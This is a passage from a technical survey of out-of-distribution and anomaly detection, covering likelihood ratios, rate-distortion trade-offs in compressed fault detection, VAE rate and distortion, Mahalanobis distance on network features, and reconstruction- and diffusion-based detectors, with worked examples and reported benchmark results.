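A likelihood ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, the ratio of OOD to ID density is 0.37 at x = 0.5 and 7.4 at x = 2. Changing to the new coordinates divides both densities at each point by the same slope, so the ratios stay the same. But someone has to choose the second density, and it must be in the same coordinates as the first. A plain density score implicitly uses the uniform density in its own coordinates as the second density.

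It is less clear that coordinates explain the likelihood paradox, although Kamkari and colleagues say Le Lan and Dinh argued that they do. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns probabilities, not densities, to the possible values of each pixel. Relabeling a finite set of images doesn't change their probabilities, so there is no derivative to correct for, and the paradox still appeared. The entropy of the source is enough to produce it. The coordinate objection is more relevant to the remedy than to the cause of the paradox, because fitting the density more accurately doesn't guarantee that it will rank inputs usefully.

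### Better density models that detect worse

Li and colleagues go further and argue that making a density model more accurate can make it worse at detection, even in one dimension. Let ID data follow N(0,1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let OOD data follow N(2,1). The density model is N(μ,1), and the detector flags inputs of low density, which are those far from μ. The model is most accurate at μ = 0, but detection is best as μ approaches −∞, where the model's error on the training data grows without bound.

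With μ = 0, AUROC is 0.855, lowered because the detector also flags inputs far below zero, where OOD data rarely fall. With μ = −2, inputs far from μ are nearly always large, and AUROC rises to 0.921, which equals the maximum to three decimals. But this shift in μ adds 2 nats of code length per ID input.

But the improvement comes entirely from knowing which side the OOD data are on. If they follow N(−2,1) instead, the accurate model still gets 0.855, while the model with μ = −2 falls to 0.145. A wrong model can beat the right one when its error happens to match the OOD data, whereas the correct density works equally well on either side. The example shows that a user can't tell from accuracy on ID data which model will detect better, but it doesn't show that poor models are better detectors in general.

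Their experiments on images fit this reading. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, then degraded it step by step, replacing the measured covariance with the identity matrix. At each step, the mixture fit ID data worse but detected photographs from unseen classes better. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond some point AUROC fell as the fit improved. A large diffusion model failed badly at detecting photographs of textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

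Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models capturing detail that is irrelevant to what the user wants to detect. Suppose a training set is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures the breeds correctly gives each dog breed one hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. The code for a dog is therefore 6.6 bits longer than the code for a cat, so dogs look more unfamiliar, which is useless to someone who wants to detect trucks. A model that distinguished only "dog" from "cat" would be less informative about the data but better suited to the task. The right level of detail depends on what the user counts as OOD, and the training data alone don't determine it.

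One can accept all this and still defend density by arguing that it should be measured in a better space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes roughly this position and proves that density is the right score when OOD data are uniformly distributed. Meeting that condition and handling the dog-breed example both require a representation that drops irrelevant detail but keeps whatever would separate OOD inputs from the training data.

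## Rate and distortion as two separate signals

A lossy compressor drops detail by design, so it yields two scores for each input, the rate and the distortion. If the compressor is fitted to normal data, an input can be unusual in the parts the compressor keeps, which raises its rate, or in the parts it drops, which raises its distortion. A detector that uses only one score will miss some of these inputs.

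### A compressor for two sensor readings

Suppose a machine reports its temperature and its vibration, each as a deviation from its mean. In normal operation the two are independent Gaussians, with variance 4 for temperature and 0.1 for vibration. The distortion is the squared error summed over both readings.

Compressing a Gaussian reading of variance λ to an average squared error of θ takes ½ ln(λ/θ) nats. A small extra rate r then reduces the error by 2θr, so extra rate reduces error most where the error is largest. The best compressor therefore brings all the errors down to a common level θ, a procedure called reverse water-filling. A reading whose variance is already below θ gets no rate, and the decoder fills in the mean.

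With θ = 0.25, temperature gets ½ ln 16 = 1.39 nats and vibration gets none. The average squared error is 0.25 for temperature and 0.1 for vibration, or 0.35 in total. Adding rate to vibration would reduce error less than half as fast as adding it to temperature.

A single input can cost more or less than the average. The optimal code replaces a temperature x by a random value with mean (1 − θ/λ)x and variance θ(1 − θ/λ), so here it shrinks x by a sixteenth and adds some noise. (Practical codes approach this behavior by coding many readings together.) The KL divergence of this distribution from the marginal, a Gaussian with variance λ − θ, is the rate for that reading:

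rate = ½ ln(λ/θ) + ½ (1 − θ/λ)(x²/λ − 1),

expected squared error = (θ/λ)² x² + θ(1 − θ/λ).

| Input | Temperature | Vibration | Rate, nats | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Hot | 10 | 0.32 | 12.64 | 0.73 |
| Shaking | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 4.25 |

The hot input is five standard deviations from the mean. Its rate rises to about 12.6 nats, but its expected squared error on temperature rises only from 0.25 to about 0.62, because the code captures most of the deviation. An error threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs would still accept the hot input nearly four times in five. The shaking input is more extreme, at 6.3 standard deviations from the mean. Its squared error on vibration is 4, compared with an average of 0.1, but its rate is exactly the same as the typical input's.

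The units determine which reading the compressor discards. If an engineer recorded vibration in units ten times smaller, its variance would be 10, the compressor would allocate more rate to it than to temperature, and the same shaking would show up in the rate instead of the error. This happens because squared error weights one unit of temperature the same as one unit of vibration, which nothing in the data justifies.

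A detector that receives only the compressed signal can't compute the error. The decoded vibration is zero whatever the machine does, so input from a shaking machine looks the same as typical input to any detector, even one designed for vibration faults.

### Detection from the compressed signal

In industrial monitoring, sensors often compress their data before sending it, and software further along looks for faults in the compressed stream. In *Anomaly Detection based on Compressed Data*, Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the difference between normal and faulty signals remains after compression. They tuned the compressor to the normal signal, passed faulty signals through it, and compared the outputs using two measures of distinguishability, which later work calls Z and J.

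Z describes a detector that knows only the normal signal. Such a detector can build a code for normal outputs and check whether faulty outputs need a different length:

Z = | average code length of faulty outputs − average code length of normal outputs |.

J is the KL divergence of the faulty outputs from the normal ones plus the KL divergence of the normal outputs from the faulty ones. This sum equals the average log-likelihood ratio of faulty outputs minus that of normal outputs. J describes a detector that knows both distributions, so it can use the likelihood ratio.

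Suppose the machine develops a fault that leaves the total variance at 4.1 but splits it evenly, with 2.05 for each reading. The measures then depend on the error level θ as follows:

| Error level θ | Code length, faulty minus normal | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no compression) | +9.51 nats | 9.51 nats |
| 0.098 | 0 | 0.29 nats |
| 0.25 | −0.23 nats | 0.19 nats |

Without compression, the fault is detectable from vibration, whose variance is about 20 times its normal value. At θ = 0.25, only temperature is left, and it varies less than usual, so faulty outputs get shorter codes than normal ones. Between these two settings, the difference in code length crosses zero at a θ of about 0.098, where the compressor discards less than 5% of the total variance. There, the shorter codes for temperature cancel the longer codes for vibration. J stays above zero because a detector built with knowledge of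 the fault can weigh the two changes separately.

Marchioni and colleagues prove that at least one such critical level exists for any white fault, meaning one with equal variance in every direction, if the normal signal has the same total variance but isn't white. They treat white faults as the reference case. A fault covariance matrix drawn at random with fixed total variance is white on average, and in high dimensions nearly every draw is close to white. Real faults needn't resemble random draws, though. A worn bearing or a blurred lens changes a signal in particular directions, so using white faults as the reference case is another way of assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly.

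Their simulations used Gaussian signals with 32 components and, for most detectors, a thousand random faults. Two detectors had no knowledge of the particular fault. One used code length, and the other learned a boundary around normal data, although its training set contained 1% unlabeled white noise. Both failed before distortion reached its maximum, near the level that Z predicted. A likelihood-ratio detector and a neural network trained on examples of each fault failed completely only at maximum distortion. Signals with their variance concentrated in a few components were easier to tell from faults at low distortion, but detection on them failed sooner as distortion increased.

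A compressor that keeps only the directions of highest variance needs more rate than the optimal one for the same distortion, but past the breakdown point it left faults slightly easier to detect. Autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct their inputs, showed roughly the same pattern. The recovery past the critical level is less useful than it looks, because these results count an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that the score could be reversed. Knowing when to reverse it requires examples of the faults, which a detector of this kind doesn't have.

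### Paying for distinguishability

If ordinary compression removes the evidence of a fault, one can require the compressor to keep some. Enttsel, Marchioni and colleagues (2025), in *RDD*, add this requirement to the rate-distortion problem:

minimize I(x; x̂) subject to average distortion ≤ δ and distinguishability ≥ ω.

Here x is the normal signal, x̂ its compressed version, and the distinguishability is either Z or J. With ω = 0 the problem is the ordinary one. Solving it for arbitrary signals is extremely difficult, so Enttsel and colleagues assume Gaussian signals with independent components and a code that treats each component as in the sensor example. If ξⱼ is the share of component j's variance that survives compression, and λⱼ is its normal variance, then in nats

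rate = −½ Σ ln(1 − ξⱼ),

distortion = Σ λⱼ(1 − ξⱼ),

Z = ½ |Σ rⱼξⱼ|,

J = ½ Σ (rⱼξⱼ)² / (1 − rⱼξⱼ),

where rⱼ is 1 minus the ratio of faulty to normal variance.

In these formulas, the rate weights both sensor readings equally. Distortion weights them by their variances, so temperature counts 40 times as much as vibration. Z weights them by r, which is 0.49 for temperature and −19.5 for vibration, so vibration counts 40 times as much as temperature. The conflict arises because a compressor that minimizes distortion drops the vibration reading, which Z depends on most.

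Keeping half of the vibration variance costs ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats. The engineer can pay for it with a higher total rate or with a larger error on temperature:

| Compressor | Error on temperature | Error on vibration | Rate, nats | Total distortion | Z, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Higher rate | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.35 | 4.65 |
| Higher distortion | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.55 | 4.66 |

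Z rises about twentyfold for an 18% increase in rate. The rate for a single input also becomes informative about vibration. Vibration alone now adds about 10 nats to the rate for the shaking input, where it used to add nothing.

Enttsel and colleagues found the same pattern for a signal with 32 components, a total variance of 32 and an allowed distortion of 10. The ordinary compressor dropped the low-variance components. Under a constraint on Z, the compressor moved some rate from the high-variance components to the lowest-variance ones. Under a constraint on J, it could also direct rate to wherever the normal and faulty variances differed most. A detector with knowledge of the fault reached the same detection performance at a lower rate. The version with Z splits into two convex problems that standard software can solve, while the version with J needs a heuristic that may not find the best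 compressor.

Three further experiments relax the assumptions. The first keeps Gaussian signals but replaces the ideal code with the Karhunen–Loève transform, which expresses a signal in its principal components, the uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Enttsel and colleagues kept m of the 32 components, trying up to 10,000 random selections for each m from 1 to 31. They rounded the kept components very finely, so nearly all the distortion came from the discarded ones. Better detection again required either a higher rate or more distortion, and this cruder scheme needed a higher rate than the ideal code for the same result.

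For real images, they modified JPEG, which cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds them. A table sets how coarsely to round each coefficient. They estimated the coefficients' variances from the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, treated the coefficients as independent Gaussians, and derived the table from their optimization problem. With an allowed distortion of 0.3 and no constraint on Z, the table distorted high frequencies the most, as standard JPEG tables do. With ω set to 1,000, it preserved high frequencies better than medium ones, although the medium ones carry more of a normal digit. On digits mixed with uniform noise, detection improved as the theory predicted, again with a higher rate or distortion. This test favors the method because uniform noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, much as a white fault does.

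The last experiment drops the Gaussian assumption for both signals and code. An autoencoder reduced each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 128 and rounded each of those to one of L levels. Enttsel and colleagues varied L from 2 to 512. They trained the network to minimize

mean squared error + (β/128) × squared length of the latent vector,

with β at zero or between 10⁻⁶ and 1,000. The second term packs normal images close together around the origin, which should leave unfamiliar ones outside. Gaussian blur served as the anomaly. Detection again depended on both rate and distortion in the expected way. Since the penalty on length isn't Z, this supports the general trade-off more than the specific formulas.

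### Rate and distortion in deep generative models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) computes both a rate and a distortion for every image. Its encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, and its decoder assigns probabilities to images given a latent vector. The rate is the KL divergence of the encoding from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The distortion is the expected negative log probability of the original image under the decoder. Their sum is at least the image's code length under the model, so a VAE gives only a lower bound on the density.

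Adding rate and distortion can work well. In the sensor example, one unit of error counts as 1/(2θ) = 2 nats of rate. The hot input's total then exceeds the average by 12 nats, exactly the excess in its uncompressed code length. The shaking input's total exceeds the average by 7.8 nats, which is only 40% of its excess in the uncompressed code but enough to notice. However, a low rate can hide a high error in the sum, just as shorter temperature codes canceled longer vibration codes.

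Density-of-states estimation avoids this by keeping the rate and the distortion separate. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) applied it to five statistics from a VAE, including these two. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.998, compared with 0.931 for the likelihood alone. The comparison doesn't show how much the rate and the distortion each contributed.

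Morningstar and colleagues also tested Glow, which has no rate or distortion, but its log density is the sum of a latent term and a volume term. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 images, AUROC was 0.404 for density and 0.634 for the typicality test. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the failure on this pair to a fundamental limitation of generative models. When Morningstar and colleagues scored the latent term, the volume term and the total together, AUROC rose to between 0.861 and 0.949, depending on the density estimator. Splitting the sum helped much less with near OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the best AUROC was 0.571.

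One can also discard the decoder and keep only the rate, as Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos (2020), in *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection*, did. They trained an encoder only to minimize the average rate on normal data, expecting a higher rate on anomalies. If the encoder outputs mean μ and standard deviation σ for a latent coordinate, the rate for that coordinate is

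ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − ½.

Park and colleagues average this over several passes with parts of the network randomly switched off, which raises the score when the passes disagree. They report competitive results, but the training objective is flawed because an encoder can minimize it perfectly by outputting μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which gives every anomaly a rate of zero too. The method works only if the network learns this output for normal data and does not extend it to other inputs.

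### How far the Gaussian model carries to networks

The Gaussian theory predicts that low-variance directions, which a compressor drops first, contain much of the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. One can test this on a classifier's internal features with the Mahalanobis distance, Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the input's deviation along principal component i and λᵢ is the variance of normal data along that component. This distance is twice the Gaussian code length, up to an additive constant. In the sensor example, it is 2 for the typical input, 26 for the hot one and 41 for the shaking one, so it detects both faults as long as no components have been dropped.

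Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split this sum for a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose features have 512 components. They measured how well each part classified CIFAR-10 images and how well it detected SVHN:

| Components | Classification accuracy | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9, highest variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
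| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

A compressor could drop 503 of the 512 components without losing accuracy, but detection would get worse. The dropped components would have been enough for detection on their own. This agrees with the theory, although the other nine components, which have high variance, also detected SVHN fairly well.

Later work found a weaker or less regular pattern. *MaRS* (2026) found that the ratio of OOD deviation to normal variance was on average 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which changes in an image artifact's color can fall along high-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis distance gives them little weight. This may explain why artifacts with very unusual colors can be harder to detect than less unusual ones.

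Low variance is also different from irrelevance to the classifier, although the two coincided in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that no theory connects them, and found that the direction that leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged aligned most strongly with the highest-variance component. A compressor that keeps what matters for the label can therefore drop different evidence from one that keeps the most variance.

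Variance may be a poor guide to which directions matter. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) selected components by how well they detected known anomalies in categories such as bottles, carpets and hazelnuts. Using 30 to 40 components chosen this way worked better than using any number chosen by high or low variance, and in several categories fewer than ten components gave a perfect AUROC. But the selections didn't generalize well, so they are little help in detecting unseen anomalies.

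How close the features are to Gaussian varies between networks. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their vectors would have similar lengths, like samples from the Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths varied far more in SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier with 1,024 features. For this network, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes. The FPR95 was 31.3% for another network, which was a less accurate classifier but had features close to Gaussian.

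In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors got low OOD scores whether or not they were familiar. Images of a single color often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors, so a detector can accept them for that reason alone. Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length one before computing the distance. This brought the features closer to Gaussian in the networks where they had deviated most, and it consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models.

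Another remedy is to score high-variance and low-variance directions separately, much like keeping rate and distortion separate. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this using the distance to a nearby training example. They rescale features to length one and split them into a principal part and a residual part. They then measure the distance in each part, express it in standard deviations of normal distances, and add the two with a chosen weight. The table compares the FPR95 of this split score and a single distance over all features.

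| Trained on | OOD images | Single distance | Split score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of seven sets | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | Average of seven sets | 57.1% | 54.6% |

The gain on MNIST is large, but the classifier's highest output probability already achieved 2.8% there, and a score computed from all its class outputs achieved 0.01%. Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness of the single distance to high-variance directions outweighing the rest. That can't fully explain failures on simple images, because the Mahalanobis distance corrects for variance and still accepted practically every MNIST image in the same experiment. Given what Müller and Hein found, short feature vectors are a plausible cause. If so, some of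 the evidence was lost before any score could weight it.

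## Reconstruction error in autoencoders and diffusion models

Many detectors ignore the rate and score an input by its distortion alone. An autoencoder consists of an encoder g, which turns an input x into a short latent vector, and a decoder h, which turns that vector back into an input. Training minimizes the average error on normal data. The reconstruction score of a new input is its own error,

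s(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖².

The method assumes that a network trained to reconstruct normal data will reconstruct other data badly. The training objective does not enforce this, because it penalizes only errors on normal data.

### Small errors on unfamiliar inputs

The assumption already fails for linear autoencoders. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) revisits a proof that a fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the principal components with the highest variance. Such an autoencoder therefore reproduces any input made up only of those components, however extreme. For the machine with two sensors, a linear autoencoder with one latent number keeps temperature. A reading with average vibration and a temperature 1,000 units above the mean has an error of zero, while normal readings have an average error of 0.1. Reconstruction error leaves out the rate,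 which is where extreme heat showed up in the previous section.

Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can fail in the same way. Far enough from the training data, no unit switches on or off, so the network behaves linearly. In two-dimensional experiments, Bouman and Heskes found areas where the reconstruction error was close to zero both well outside the training data and between two clusters. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly prevented the low errors well outside the data but not those between the clusters.

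Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a latent vector of only two numbers. They searched the latent space and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Since they constructed this image deliberately, it doesn't show how often natural anomalies escape detection. Whether such failures occurred also depended on the random seed, the choice of digits and even the training epoch. A user with only normal data can't tell from the errors whether a detector has this problem, so they recommend running a similar search on any trained autoencoder. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions for reliable detection as insufficiently understood.

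The width of the bottleneck, meaning the size of the latent vector, affects which inputs escape. Suppose images have four components, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and a linear autoencoder keeps the first few. The error is then the energy in the components that it drops:

| Images | Energy per component | Keep 1 | Keep 2 | Keep 3 | Keep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
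| Smooth OOD | 1, 9, 0.2, 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Textured OOD | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

With one component, both kinds of OOD image have larger average errors than normal images, but the errors on normal images are also large and variable, so the scores overlap heavily. With two or three components, the smooth images have smaller errors than the normal ones because they have little fine detail to lose. With all four, the autoencoder reproduces every image exactly.

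The same happens with real images. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and used its reconstruction error to detect SVHN's house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.032. Swapping the datasets gave an AUROC of 0.994. They found no bottleneck setting that worked for every pair of datasets. For one variant, which decodes from a bank of stored patterns, adding a layer and enlarging the bank raised the AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 for FashionMNIST against MNIST but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

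### Rate plus distortion in the VAE bound

Training a VAE minimizes its rate plus its distortion, a sum that is never less than the image's code length. This follows from the model's probability for an image, p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz, where p(z) is the prior and p(x|z) is the decoder. The same integral is the average of p(z) p(x|z) / q(z|x) over latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). The negative logarithm of an average is never more than the average of the negative logarithms, so

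−log p(x) ≤ E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) = distortion + rate.

The two sides differ by KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)), the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the one the decoder and prior imply for this image.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, average these quantities over the data and show that

H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data, D the average distortion and R the average rate. The total D + R therefore can't fall below H, but a flexible enough model can reach H with any split between the two. In a toy experiment, they generated data from a hidden variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. Ordinary VAE training reproduced the data distribution with a rate of 0.0002 nats, so the latent vector was practically useless. When they trained the same model toward a rate of 0.5 nats, it reproduced the distribution just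 as well with a rate of 0.4999.

What a VAE's reconstruction error means for detection depends on how the code length is split between rate and distortion. At a rate of zero, the decoder ignores the latent vector and the distortion is the image's whole code length, so it is subject to the likelihood paradox. For a single image, a low rate can also offset a high distortion in the total, or the reverse.

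### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that VAEs rebuilt many OOD images surprisingly well. Their score instead measures how much a custom encoding would help. They first compute the bound for an image with the trained encoder. They then freeze the decoder, adjust the encoder for that one image until the bound stops improving, and take the difference:

regret = (rate + distortion) with the trained encoder − (rate + distortion) with the adjusted encoder.

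For example, if the trained encoder gives a rate of 30 nats and a distortion of 5,050, and the adjusted one gives 45 and 4,985, the regret is 50 nats.

The gap formula above explains why this can avoid the likelihood paradox. Each total is the image's code length plus the encoder's error. The decoder hasn't changed, so the code length is the same in both, and subtracting one total from the other leaves only the avoidable part of the encoder's error. The score therefore relies on an encoder trained on normal data encoding other data badly. If the encoder worked equally well on all data, the regret would be zero for every input.

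For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, using regret instead of likelihood raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.161 to 0.876. For one trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.165 to 0.999. Photographs with textures closer to CIFAR-10 were harder to detect, and regret scored 0.714 on celebrity faces and 0.691 on LSUN, a collection of scenes. Correcting the CIFAR-10 VAE's likelihood by compressed file size did slightly better than regret on SVHN, at 0.912, but scored 0.032 on random noise, where regret scored 0.994.

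Restricting the adjustment to the encoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder too, AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.195, because the network could then fit any single image. Varying the training weight on the rate from 0.1 to 10 made little difference to either score. Computing the regret took under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as computing their estimate of the likelihood.

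### An autoencoder whose rate tracks density

Kato, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space*, use the rate as the score. Their method, RaDOGAGA, trains the autoencoder so that this rate follows the density of the data. It decodes each latent vector z twice, once as it is, giving x̂, and once with random noise of fixed variance added, giving x̌. The loss is

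−log P(z) + λ₁ log D(x, x̂) + λ₂ D(x̂, x̌),

where P is a learned density over latent vectors and D is a distortion measure. The first term is the rate, and the second rewards accurate reconstruction. The third penalizes the damage done by the noise. Without it, the encoder could lower the rate by squeezing all the data into a tiny region.

In one dimension, suppose moving z by one unit moves the output by J. Then P(z) = J p(x), so the rate is −log p(x) − log J. With squared error, noise of variance σ² adds λ₂σ²J² to the loss. The sum is lowest at J² = 1/(2λ₂σ²), which is the same for every x. The decoder therefore stretches space evenly, so the latent density is proportional to the data density. The uneven stretching in the earlier tanh example could reverse which of two inputs looked more unfamiliar. RaDOGAGA removes this distortion of density relative to a measure D, which the user still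 has to choose.

On synthetic data with three clusters, the latent density had a correlation of 0.998 with the true density, compared with 0.882 for DAGMM, a similar autoencoder without the noise term. Kato and colleagues then compared the two methods on real tabular data using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their method scored 0.964 on network intrusions and 0.670 on thyroid records, compared with 0.950 and 0.476 for DAGMM.

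These results don't measure how well the rate works as a score by itself, because Kato and colleagues added two measures of reconstruction quality to the latent vector before computing its density. Adding them makes sense because the proportionality holds only near the training data, where reconstruction is accurate. They also set each threshold using the share of anomalies, which a user wouldn't normally know. *Lossy Compression for Robust Unsupervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) later adapted the loss to time series, using rounded latent values.

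### Denoising from many levels

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images, and repeated denoising can turn pure noise into a new image. If the noise covers only part of an image's information, the model instead tries to rebuild that image. Graham and colleagues use this as an autoencoder whose bottleneck they can adjust after training:

1. Add noise to the test image at 100 levels, from slight to almost total.
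2. Denoise each noisy version step by step until the model produces a clean image.
3. Compare each result with the original using mean squared error and LPIPS, the distance between the two images in the internal features of an image classifier.
4. Express each of the 200 distances in standard deviations from its average on held-out normal images, and average them.

With a model trained on SVHN, normal images stayed recognizable up to about level 500 or 600 out of 1,000. OOD images started to change after level 100 and hardly resembled the originals by level 400. Above level 700, the model mostly generated new images regardless of the input.

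The method beat density-of-states estimation on 13 of 15 dataset pairs, and on medical scans its AUROC was at least 0.993. The table separates the effect of the noise levels from that of the distance measure, with the training set first in each pair:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, faces | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.032 | 0.753 | 0.994 |
| One noise level, squared error | 0.378 | 0.602 | 0.904 |
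| 100 levels, squared error | 0.402 | 0.703 | 0.973 |
| 100 levels, LPIPS | 0.985 | 0.505 | 0.923 |
| 100 levels, both | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.990 |

Using many levels helped on all three pairs, but only slightly on house numbers, where nearly all of the gain came from LPIPS. LPIPS uses a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, so the detector drew on information from outside its own training set. On faces, LPIPS did no better than chance, which again shows how much the results depend on the choice of distortion measure.

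### Noise levels as points on a rate-distortion curve

In compression, a noisy image can naturally be treated as a lossy code for the original. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) splits a diffusion model's code length for CIFAR-10 images into a rate of 1.78 bits per dimension and a distortion of 1.97. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) treats the image at any noise level as a lossy version of the original that takes roughly as many bits to encode as the mutual information between the two. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022) analyzes this kind of compressor with rate-distortion theory.

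For a single Gaussian value with variance 1, adding noise of variance 1 leaves half a bit of information about the value, and the best denoiser has an average squared error of 0.5. Noise of variance 1/3 leaves 1 bit and an error of 0.25. Both points lie on the rate-distortion curve. If an image has components of unequal variance, adding the same noise to each is not the optimal code, so the points lie above the curve.

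Applying this to OOD detection is an interpretation. Graham and colleagues call the noise a variable information bottleneck, and *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which uses denoising errors in reinforcement learning, makes the same comparison, but neither score includes a rate. On this interpretation, the 100 noise levels sample an image's distortion at 100 average rates. They do not measure the individual image's rate, which revealed the overheated machine.

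### Why denoising can favor the wrong images

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a formula for when the score fails. If the denoiser is the best possible one for normal data, then at any noise level

average OOD error − average normal error = difference in difficulty + cost of the wrong denoiser.

The difference in difficulty is the error on OOD data of a denoiser made for that data, minus the error on normal data of a denoiser made for normal data. Unlike the second term, it can be negative. The likelihood paradox has the same structure, in which the entropy of the source outweighs its divergence from the model.

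Suppose normal data have variance 4, OOD data have variance 0.25 and the same mean, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser for normal data multiplies each noisy value by 4/5. Its average squared error is 0.80 on normal data and 0.65 on OOD data. The best denoiser for OOD data would have an error of 0.20 on them, so using the wrong denoiser adds 0.45. The OOD error is still lower because the lowest achievable error is 0.60 lower for OOD data than for normal data.

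DUO supplements reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly an internal layer of the denoiser responds to small changes to the noisy image in 32 random directions. Javid and colleagues motivate this with an example in which normal images lie on two parallel sheets and OOD images lie halfway between them. Under heavy noise, an image could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser's output falls near the middle and reconstructs the OOD images well. But uncertainty between the sheets is greatest in the middle, so a small change to the input shifts the output more there. DUO uses the layer whose responses best separate normal images from rotated and flipped copies. This selection needs no OOD data, but it assumes that a layer sensitive to rotations and flips is also sensitive to other kinds of unfamiliar images.

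### Following the path to noise

Other diffusion detectors don't reconstruct the image, a shift noted in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025). A diffusion model can turn an image into noise along a deterministic path. At each step, the model's noise prediction is a rescaled gradient of the log density of noisy data. Diffusion researchers call this gradient the score, which is different from a detection score.

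Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, connect these gradients to KL divergence. If two distributions φ and ψ go through the same noising process, then

KL(φ‖ψ) = ½ ∫ w(t) E‖ε_φ(x_t, t) − ε_ψ(x_t, t)‖² dt,

where ε_φ and ε_ψ are the ideal noise predictions for the two distributions, w(t) is a positive weight, and the average is over noisy samples from φ. No divergence remains at the end because both distributions have become the same Gaussian.

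The formula requires both distributions, but a detector has only one, so Heng and colleagues' method, DiffPath, sums the length of a single model's predictions along the path. It fits a simple density to this statistic on the training images and flags inputs with unusual values. The theorem motivates this substitution but doesn't justify it, because two predictions can have the same length and point in opposite directions, so the statistic can miss a difference between them. Inverting the sign of every pixel in CIFAR-10 images caused this failure in a version based on how quickly the predictions change, which had an AUROC of 0.500. A version with six statistics, some of which preserve signs, reached 0.994.

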